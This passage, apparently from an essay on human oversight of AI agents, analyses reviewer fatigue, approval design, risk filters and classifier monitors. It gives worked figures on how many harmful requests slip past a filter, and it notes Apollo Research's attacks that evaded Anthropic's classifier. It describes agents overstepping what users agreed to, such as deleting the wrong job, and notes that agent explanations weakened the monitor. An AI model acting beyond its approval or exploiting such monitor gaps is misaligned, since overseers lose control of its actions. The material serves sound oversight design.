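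Skill could also disappear because fewer people acquire it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers. In a staff study from December 2025, an Anthropic engineer said junior colleagues were coming with questions less often.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and could present related actions together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and ensure that the person who approves an action doesn't gain from its approval. Another suggestion is to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do with baggage screeners.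 Breaks, rotation and planted errors have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice their own tiredness.

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Tracking how long people take over each decision is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may simply wait before they click. Early evidence suggests that people dislike interfaces that make them think harder, even when these reduce the kind of over-reliance on AI assistance seen in experiments.

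Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi dispute the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and needs someone to authorize it, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is convincing, but the evidence on adaptation is mixed. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which could mean they are learning when to step in, although nobody has shown that they interrupt at the right moments.

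Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that these help, but they also take attention to read, can be wrong, and may persuade people to accept a bad decision. Improving the interface would not make up for a six-hour shift of approvals either.

### One hour and 600 requests

Suppose a person has one hour to review an agent's 600 requests, six of which are harmful. Reviewing all of them leaves six seconds per request. If the person catches 20% of the harmful ones at that speed, they stop 1.2 on average. If a filter instead picks the 30 riskiest requests and lets the rest through, the person has two minutes for each of the 30 and might catch 80% of the harmful ones they see. These numbers are assumptions, though 20% is close to the share Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions.

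| Share of harmful requests the filter passes on | Harmful requests the person sees | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5% (30 requests picked at random) | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The filter is worth using only if it sends more than a quarter of the harmful requests to the reviewer. The break-even point is the detection rate in hurried review divided by the rate in careful review, here 20% / 80% = 25%. If two minutes of review raised detection to only 40%, the filter would have to send more than half.

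Counting harmful requests gives them all equal weight, even if some would do far more damage than others. Suppose one of the six would do $95,000 of damage and the other five $1,000 each. A filter that misses the largest and shows the person the other five catches 83% of the harmful requests but only 5% of the harm, so the person would do better to skim all 600.

Anthropic's first-stage filter gives a rough idea of what is achievable. At its measured error rates, it would flag about 5.6 of the six harmful requests and 50 of the 594 harmless ones, leaving the person about a minute for each of the 56. The full classifier, on its own, would block about five of the six harmful requests and two or three harmless ones. That is slightly better than the best case in the table, so it isn't obvious that a person should make the final decision on every risky request.

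People may be more useful where the classifier lacks information. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. That user could say in seconds whether they did. Routing training labels to people has a different purpose, which is to replace labels the AI has probably got wrong.

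### Designing the requests that remain

The easiest improvement is to stop asking people to approve actions that can't do much harm. Every needless request takes attention and makes people more used to clicking "approve". However, people who get fewer requests also see less of the agent's work, so they may have lost track of what it is doing when a serious request arrives.

Stakes and reversibility are a reasonable basis for grouping the rest. A programmer can review 40 edits to one feature together once it is finished, because each edit is easy to undo, but deleting a shared database needs a separate decision beforehand. Approving a plan at the start can replace many small approvals, and the 39% rejection rate suggests people engage with plans. But an agent may depart from its plan, so approval shouldn't cover irreversible steps the plan didn't mention.

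Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. An approval request that read only "Delete the user's job?" would repeat the agent's mistake, but the user might catch it if the request included the job's owner and start time, taken directly from the computer system. For a similar reason, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier. It found that including them along with the results of the agent's actions made the classifier worse at spotting agents that had overstepped.

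The people reviewing the 30 riskiest requests never see the other 570, so somebody also has to check what the filter lets through. Random checks are unbiased but slow. If three harmful requests remain among every 570, a sample of 30 has only about a 15% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take nearly 570 checks, or about 19 hours at two minutes each.

Planting known harmful requests gives an answer much sooner. If a filter flags 45 of 50, it probably flags far more than a quarter of requests like those. Real failures may not resemble the planted ones, so a few random checks are still worthwhile. The test also needs repeating whenever the filter changes. After Apollo Research, a safety lab, found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier and Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the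 old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.
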